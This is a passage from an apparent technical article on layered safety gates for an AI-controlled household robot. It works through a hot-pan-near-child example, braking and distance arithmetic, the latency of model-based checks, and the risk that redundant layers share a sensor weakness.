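Their example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. In their design, the monitor sets the action gate's minimum distance between the pan and the child to 1 m, compared with 0.3 m for an ordinary object. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If it can't keep that distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand.

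The example is a thought experiment with illustrative distances. With the braking figures used above and a child moving at 1.6 m/s, a gap of 0.3 m would be enough only if the arm moved at just under 0.25 m/s. A gap of 1 m would allow about 1.1 m/s, without accounting for sensor errors or the child's reach. The action gate would therefore have to control speed as well as distance. It would also need a performance level before anyone could rely on it as a safety-rated function.

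Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the decision gate may need a large AI model, which takes time to respond. They suggest having the action gate make the robot more cautious until the decision gate finishes its check. They also warn that models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes.

A second layer can lose much of its benefit if it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose the stop relies on the same camera as the model, and glare hides the person from both in 1% of the cases where the model issues a dangerous command. If the model issues one dangerous command every 1,000 hours, the stop will fail to prevent a dangerous movement about once in 100,000 hours, more than 20 times as often as with the independent stop. A laser scanner that works despite the glare could reduce this risk, but a more reliable processor would not.
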